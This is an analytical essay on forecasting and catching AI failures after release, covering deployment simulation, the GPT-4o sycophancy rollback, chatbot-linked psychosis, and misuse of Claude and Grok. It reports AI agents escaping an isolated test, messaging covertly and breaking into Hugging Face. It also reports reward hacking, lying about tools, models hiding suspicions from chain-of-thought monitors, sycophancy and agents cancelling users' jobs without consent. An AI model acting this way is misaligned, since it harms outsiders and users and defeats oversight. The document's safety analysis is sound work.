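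Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long responses. Their method starts from random prompts, keeps the ones that come closest to the behaviour, searches near those, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive stages. But the prompts come from a mathematical rule for stringing words together, not from people. Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how common the behaviour will be in use.

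### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in service has a better source of test prompts in the messages people typed to that model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

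They remove identifying details from recent conversations with the old model and pick user messages at random. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described, and a language model grader counts the known kinds. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same grader counts that misbehaviour in real traffic, so anyone with both sets of figures can check the forecast.

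Williams and colleagues applied this to four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, including hate, help with violence and the reinforcement of delusions. Most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing a tool's output.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced either set, but the final forecasts did not exist when OpenAI released the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

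### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

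The gap is large, but it is based on only 13 cases. Only four of them involve GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two. Three of the older tests' six failures were ties, because no model produced extremist content in those tests. When small changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and the challenging prompts got 16.

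OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the rates themselves. A true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated as about 15 or about 7. That is accurate enough to be useful, but the results did not support the team's prediction that the simulation would beat a naive baseline, which assumes every rate stays the same as under the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

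Williams and colleagues reply that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the naive guess hard to beat. Where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. These are the changes that a developer most needs to hear about, but nobody knows for certain which categories they are until after release. A selection of the figures, per 100,000 responses, shows how uneven the forecasts were:

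| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, in time for a developer to act. It also predicted a slight fall in responses that encourage emotional reliance, but these rose by a factor of about 2.5. Emotional reliance was a late addition to OpenAI's standard tests.

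### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is both the worst miss in the table and the method's best success. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. OpenAI traces the behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release.

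Nobody had written a test for calculator hacking because nobody had thought of it. Replaying conversations has an advantage here over the method of Jones and colleagues, which has to start with a named behaviour. But the evidence for this advantage is one fairly common misbehaviour, found in hindsight, and Williams and colleagues call it limited. They also found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and conclude that none occurs more often than about 3 times in 100,000. This assumes their audit catches every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

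For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses. The true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users and model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rate had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up caused most of the large errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the problem was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

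The diagnosis is encouraging because engineers can repair a set-up but can't stop users from changing their behavior. Until a later set of blind forecasts confirms that the repair worked, a developer who sees a low forecast has to allow for an error of this size.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently as a result. If a model behaves well only when it spots a test, a million test conversations without a failure provide very little evidence about its behaviour in use, and the 3/n bound no longer applies.

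GPT-5.2 can easily recognize most traditional tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the copies classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations lack these signs because real users wrote them.

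The results are similar for the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation.

These counts include only what the model writes down. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied an earlier model, o3, during a stage of training that was aimed only at capabilities and contained no alignment exercises. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Between the end of the stage and release, in one test that tempts the model to falsify a log, its written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model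 had come to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its suspicions.

The problem persists in newer models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Replayed conversations are a good way to address this because they do not rely on the model to disclose its suspicions. If a test really looks like use, the model has no clues that it is being tested, whether or not it writes its reasoning down.

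### Agents and their tools

Realistic tests are harder to build when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, edit them or contact other computers, and the results depend on the state of those files and computers at the time. Testers often cannot recreate that state, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

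Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies realistic, they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

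OpenAI now runs simulations of use before releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the graders identified misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the fall could therefore reflect a change in what Astra writes in its chain of thought rather than in how it behaves. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the model different work.

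### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations that deployment simulation needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of them. By the rule of three, a misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about 0.003% of responses may well not appear at all in a sample of this size.

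The old WildChat conversations gave surprisingly accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues report that these forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. WildChat was less useful for predicting which of two models would misbehave more. Those predictions were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

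Its errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, than in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to do long jobs with tools. An outside auditor can therefore roughly check a developer's forecasts for ordinary chat, but not yet for agents.

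Deployment simulation shrinks the practically late class by catching fairly common failures that nobody thought to test for. It can also prevent avoidably late requirements, because a routine replay does not depend on somebody remembering to look. It also makes the test of anticipation stricter, since a competent team with millions of stored conversations would now replay some of them. A large developer that skips this has a weaker excuse for a common failure than it would have had in 2024.

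### What old conversations cannot contain

The rule of three also applies to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate afterwards, which should help with rare failures of a recognisable kind. For the rest, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the new model misbehave. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

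New tools and permissions are a more basic limit. Suppose a developer lets an assistant make payments for the first time. Nobody asked the previous model to pay a bill, so its stored conversations can't be used to check whether the new assistant would pay the wrong person, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The developer can write payment tasks by hand, but then again faces the problems of guessing what users will want and writing tests that look like tests.

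In selecting stored conversations, Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A hazard found only in one of these groups would not show up in the forecast.

Use also changes over time. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during those weeks. Replaying more recent conversations should reduce this error but can't remove it, because each prefix records how people talked to the old model. The replay also stops after the new model writes one response, so it doesn't show what the user would have said next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful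 improvement. Such a simulation would have trouble with someone like the accountant in the first section, whose use of a chatbot changed over weeks partly because of what the chatbot told him.

None of these methods can reveal strictly late requirements. Stored conversations cannot show how attackers will adapt to a filter they have not yet encountered, or what a legislature will decide after seeing the product in use. A developer can guess at these developments and test the product against the guesses, but a low failure rate is then evidence only about the situations the developer guessed.

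## Hazards that appear in ordinary use

A system can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it and people are using it much as its developer intended. An update can cause such harm within days, because it changes the behaviour of a product people already rely on.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

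The problem arose in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals are used to score the model's responses. OpenAI usually tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines them in one update. The changes in this update were meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, and one of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

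Changing the relative weights of two training signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the split changes to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 with the same scores.

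OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good before launch. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to give more weight to the users' reaction. None of this testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

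The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first user receiving the update and the last one losing it.

### Could OpenAI have caught it?

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so in one sense the requirement existed before deployment and the model failed to meet it. But OpenAI did not begin adding sycophancy tests to its release process, or treat failing them as a possible reason to block a launch, until after the rollback. It then also committed to treating problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch.

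A competent team could have written both before April 2025. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that larger models tended to repeat a user's stated opinion back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. That preference was a fairly direct warning about using ratings as a reward. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A basic test would have needed only a few hundred prompts that state a mistaken opinion, run on the old and new versions.

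OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch and missed the fault because none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. The fault may have existed only once the separate changes were combined, but that would explain only why OpenAI missed it when testing the changes individually.

The testers' unease is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If they often had, overruling them was not obviously careless. The A/B test was also weak evidence, because it measured whether users liked the model, and users may like a model because it is better or because it flatters them. A larger A/B test would have had the same flaw. The argument that OpenAI could have identified the requirement earlier therefore rests mainly on the missing test, which would have taken little effort and which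 OpenAI had reason to build, given published research.

### Personal advice and delusions

OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier. This made sycophancy more dangerous, because flattering someone about a holiday plan does little damage compared with agreeing with someone who is developing a delusion and needs the chatbot to disagree.

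Østergaard, the psychiatrist whose 2023 warning was based on imaginary cases, later heard from users and their relatives about very long chatbot conversations that had turned unusual ideas into firm false beliefs. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that monthly views of Østergaard's old editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Østergaard told Aarhus University he was "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, though he still wanted the idea tested.

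Two studies of medical records have since looked for such cases. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The group found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders were among the most common problems. Some other patients seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms. Notes about chatbot use became more common over time, though Østergaard thinks part of the rise came from staff paying more attention to chatbots.

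In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. Among patients with both a diagnosis of psychosis and notes about AI, they found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

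Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose chatbot use was unrelated to their symptoms. A warning aimed at people who know they have a psychotic illness would miss most of these patients, so the developer has to require the model to respond to signs of psychosis in the conversation.

Neither study can establish that chatbots caused the harm. At the American centre, 24 of the 28 cases (86%) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, although only about 57% of the months covered do. But more people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians were asking about them. Both studies also miss any case that a clinician did not write down. Bergson and colleagues suggest that their rate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but they counted patients whom a chatbot had apparently made worse, while OpenAI counted users who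 showed possible signs of illness, whatever the cause.

### The requirements OpenAI added

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people. The figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed.

OpenAI warned that small differences in method can greatly change such estimates. Suppose 7 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all 7 but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 17 people, 10 of them by mistake.

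Besides the rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs, OpenAI added rules to its Model Spec that the model should respect users' real-world relationships and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. On OpenAI's new test for emotional reliance, 50% of responses from the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard, compared with 97% from the October version. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses of this kind fell by about 80% in real use. The improvement may not have lasted, given the rise that Williams and colleagues later measured between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The standard is also debatable in some cases, since clinicians judging whether a response was acceptable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

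Some of these requirements came later than others. OpenAI had long tested for self-harm, but its safeguards could fail in long conversations, so it added a harder test of that existing requirement. OpenAI also reported that the program that blocks harmful content sometimes let it through because it rated the content as less serious than it was. Emotional reliance is a clearer case of a requirement that could have come earlier, because OpenAI had researchers working on it by April 2025 but had not made their work part of its release process.

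The shift towards personal advice is the best candidate for something nobody could have known beforehand, since it happened only as people got used to the product. That argument is much weaker for the 2025 models than for the first release, because by 2025 OpenAI could see what people were asking about from years of conversations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The cases so far each involved one person talking to one model. In July 2026, without being asked to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

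The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of these tasks. The agents rarely gave up on them, and found ways to use shared internal software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

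Three staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the report attributes roughly 5% to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

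The explanation OpenAI (2026) first gave on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, was wrong or at least incomplete. METR and Redwood Research found that within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

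Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part, while others raised the same concern and joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no authority to act on an outside company's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A test of how one agent responds to its user would not have covered this case, because the pressure came from another agent.

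### Does internal testing count as deployment?

The ExploitGym tasks were exercises, not real deployment tasks, but they had real consequences. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible.

The evaluation was only a test if the developer's purpose determines what counts as deployment. But by that standard, a company could run a dangerous system for months without deploying it, as long as the tasks were artificial. If the outcome determines it instead, the evaluation became a deployment when it harmed an outsider. Engineers can't use that standard because they have to choose safeguards before they know the outcome.

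A more practical rule is to treat a test as deployment once the developer has evidence that the system can affect people outside the test. By that rule, this test became a deployment before July, because in late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

The classification mattered because OpenAI gave the evaluation fewer safeguards than it gave its products. It had switched off some filters to measure the models' full capability. It also did not run the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although it used them on most of its internal coding agents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that evaluations ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The aim of measuring full capability does not explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not limit what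 a model can do.

OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse. In a follow-up test, ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

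After the incident, OpenAI began requiring this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Whether these requirements came later than they had to depends on what OpenAI knew when it restarted the evaluations around 8 July. Its published timeline begins with a message on 12 May, but investigators pieced much of it together afterwards. Even so, staff knew a substantial amount by the restart. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the known problems and rebuilt the affected software, which also erased the message board, but the leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen.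 The agents set up a new message board on the day the rebuilt software came into service.

A competent team with both pieces of information would have monitored the restart, and OpenAI already had the monitors. In the July case, the requirement came later than it had to, mainly because a warning did not reach the people who needed it.

It is harder to say what anyone should have expected in early May. The agents used previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI thinks their unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. But Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that as early as the previous October, OpenAI's models had uploaded data to public websites without asking users. They add that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI,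 told Fried and Sabin that the company's controls had been insufficient and that its models had also improved faster than it expected.

### Teams that nobody keeps safe

When developers build a team of agents, each agent may do its own part while none checks whether the overall result is safe. This danger is less obvious than the one in the Hugging Face attack, whose agents were never meant to work as a team.

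Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the software had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that would kill them if missed. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of

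$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars or more. Keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half the cases. The two goals were incompatible by design, which forced the agents to choose.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not communicate with one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

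A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, reversed this order. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they did. Across the five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points. This fits the idea that responsibility was spread among the agents, although it is a statistical association and another model did the labelling. In the news task, the link was weaker and appeared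 consistently for only one model.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

Agents may also meet without belonging to any common team, because different people send them to use the same calendar or budget. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 such scenarios in four settings. They compared a single coordinating agent that served every user with a group in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. Three of the settings gave these scores with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

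| Setting and measure | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release queue (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

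In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request, in some scenarios for a medical reason. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but it arrived before the agent ordered in only 47–67% of cases.

At the clinic, where the agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents scored 81.0% when they could not message one another and 69.5% when they could, in the runs compared.

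A group's total score can also hide harm to individual users. With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

Most of these scenarios measure how well agents serve people, and only some concern safety. The clinic scenario matters most for safety because a missed appointment could injure someone. Adding three instructions, including one to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, raised Opus 5's score there from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's, but someone had to see the failure before they could write those instructions.

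A developer that sells a team of agents can look for such failures before release. Running 74 of these scenarios once with Opus 5 takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Paliskara and colleagues say that is too expensive for most researchers, but a large AI company should be able to afford it. If such a company discovers a requirement only after launch that this kind of test would have revealed, the delay was avoidable. Testing is harder when agents from different companies interact through a shared calendar or code repository. No single developer is responsible for testing that combination, because nobody releases it as a product. Each developer would also have to guess which other agents its own will interact with.

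## Misuse discovered after release

In the cases so far, no one set out to cause harm. Someone who does can study the released system, look for whatever its developer left unprotected and exploit it. This makes misuse harder to forecast than accidents, which no one is trying to cause.

### The attacker moves second

Suppose there are three routes by which someone could get dangerous help from a chatbot, and the developer can defend only two. If both sides had to choose at the same moment, the developer could pick two at random, and an attacker would succeed one time in three. But the developer has to choose before release, and the attacker can then try all three routes on the finished product. The attacker will find the undefended route and succeed every time, which is three times as often against the same defences.

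The order of moves also explains why random testing gives no useful 3/n bound on misuse. That bound concerns an average over the conversations the developer samples. Write q for the share of those conversations that take a given route and f for the chance that an attempt by that route succeeds. Testing estimates the sum on the left below, while an attacker who can choose gets the maximum on the right:

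$$\sum_i q_i f_i \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_i f_i$$

Say C is undefended, so its f is 1, but ordinary users stumble on it only once in 100 million conversations. A million test conversations will then show no failure 99% of the time, which is good evidence about ordinary traffic. For C itself, the clean test gives

$$f_C \le \frac{3}{n\,q_C} = \frac{3}{10^6 \times 10^{-8}} = 300$$

which is no bound at all, since a probability can't exceed 1. Replayed conversations are also a sample of ordinary traffic, so they give no better bound.

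The attacker in the game is stronger than most real attackers, who have to search for the open route, may lose their accounts while searching, and often give up. The developer can also respond by closing C once somebody has used it, and the outcome then depends largely on who adapts faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently Russian spies, whose AI agents reworked its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Those products were other companies' defences, but attackers and developers can adapt to each other in the same way over a chatbot's filters.

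### New goals, new routes and new users

A developer who discovers misuse may learn of a new goal, meaning a harm that nobody had listed. Suppose a town starts allotting school places by a chatbot's scores, and some parents try to manipulate the scores at other children's expense. The developer now needs a new requirement to address that harm. If nobody could have predicted the town's decision, no developer could have listed the harm beforehand, and the requirement is strictly late.

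More often, the developer learns of a new way to cause a harm it had already listed. If someone finds a way around the filter against weapons advice, the developer needs to repair the specification or the model, but the requirement that nobody builds a weapon with the chatbot's help does not change.

The developer may also learn that a new class of user can now cause a listed harm. This disproves a domain assumption, for example that only a well-funded team could carry out a certain attack. The requirement stays the same but becomes more urgent, and Learned Hand's formula shows by how much. If a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss, it is not worth buying when the yearly chance of the attack is 0.5%, because the expected loss is only $500,000. If amateurs gain the ability and the chance rises to 5%, the expected loss becomes $5 million, five times the cost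 of the safeguard.

New goals for misuse seem to be rare. Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Most of these are much older than chatbots. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, comes closest to a new goal, and it harms the developer first. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so if it had found many new goals, the report should have included them. But investigators mostly find what they are looking for, so they are most likely to overlook harms that aren't on their list.

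### Extortion and espionage with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described criminals using an AI coding agent to steal data and extort money from the data's owners. They attacked at least 17 organisations within a month, including some in healthcare and emergency services, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person with such an agent could now do what might once have taken a team.

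Weeks later, in mid-September, the company detected an espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made it public and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the intrusions succeeded. The agent carried out 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

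Anthropic discovered both operations within about seven months of first releasing Claude Code, as a preview, in February 2025. It was already banning accounts for breaking its rules on hacking in March of that year, so neither operation gave it a new requirement. After the espionage campaign, it banned the accounts involved and added ways to detect similar attacks, later including better classifiers. These measures changed the specification and the safeguards that enforce it.

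The extortion case mainly concerns a new class of user, because extortion is old but now took fewer people. The espionage case is harder to classify. A state-sponsored group could presumably have hacked these targets without Claude, so the new element was the method, with an agent doing most of the work at a scale that would otherwise have needed many people.

Much of this was predictable. The August report included a case study of a Chinese group using Claude for nearly every type of step in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. A reader could have expected a state group to eventually try a largely automated campaign. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic said in November that AI systems' hacking abilities had doubled in six months, but it is unclear how much of that increase it had measured by September. Nobody could have predicted the date, the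 targets or the method used to get past Claude's safeguards.

A year later, Anthropic reports that the spies' way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that how attackers organise the AI's work now matters more. A safeguard designed to detect expert users would therefore miss many dangerous users.

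These reports are the best public evidence on how people misuse Claude, but they come from the company that sells it. Only Anthropic can see the logs, and it can count only the misuse it caught. It also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works and that its models are powerful. Some cases have outside support. Microsoft, for instance, published its own report in July 2026 on a theft method that the apparently Russian group used. Anthropic also discloses some unflattering facts, such as that an attacker spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from a customer.

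### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), is built into his social network X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let people edit pictures on X, including pictures that others had posted. Users were soon producing sexualised images of real women and children. The dates come from *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law.

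The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Canadian office took no position on the totals.

The companies say they became aware of the problem on 28 December, four or five days after the button appeared. But users had been able to ask Grok's own account on X to edit images since about April. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin quote a person who worked with the image generator and had often seen requests to "undress" someone since that spring. This person estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A post on X in June about such requests drew more than 27 million views. The companies took about eight months from the first release of image editing on that account to act on a problem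 that their staff and millions of users could already see.

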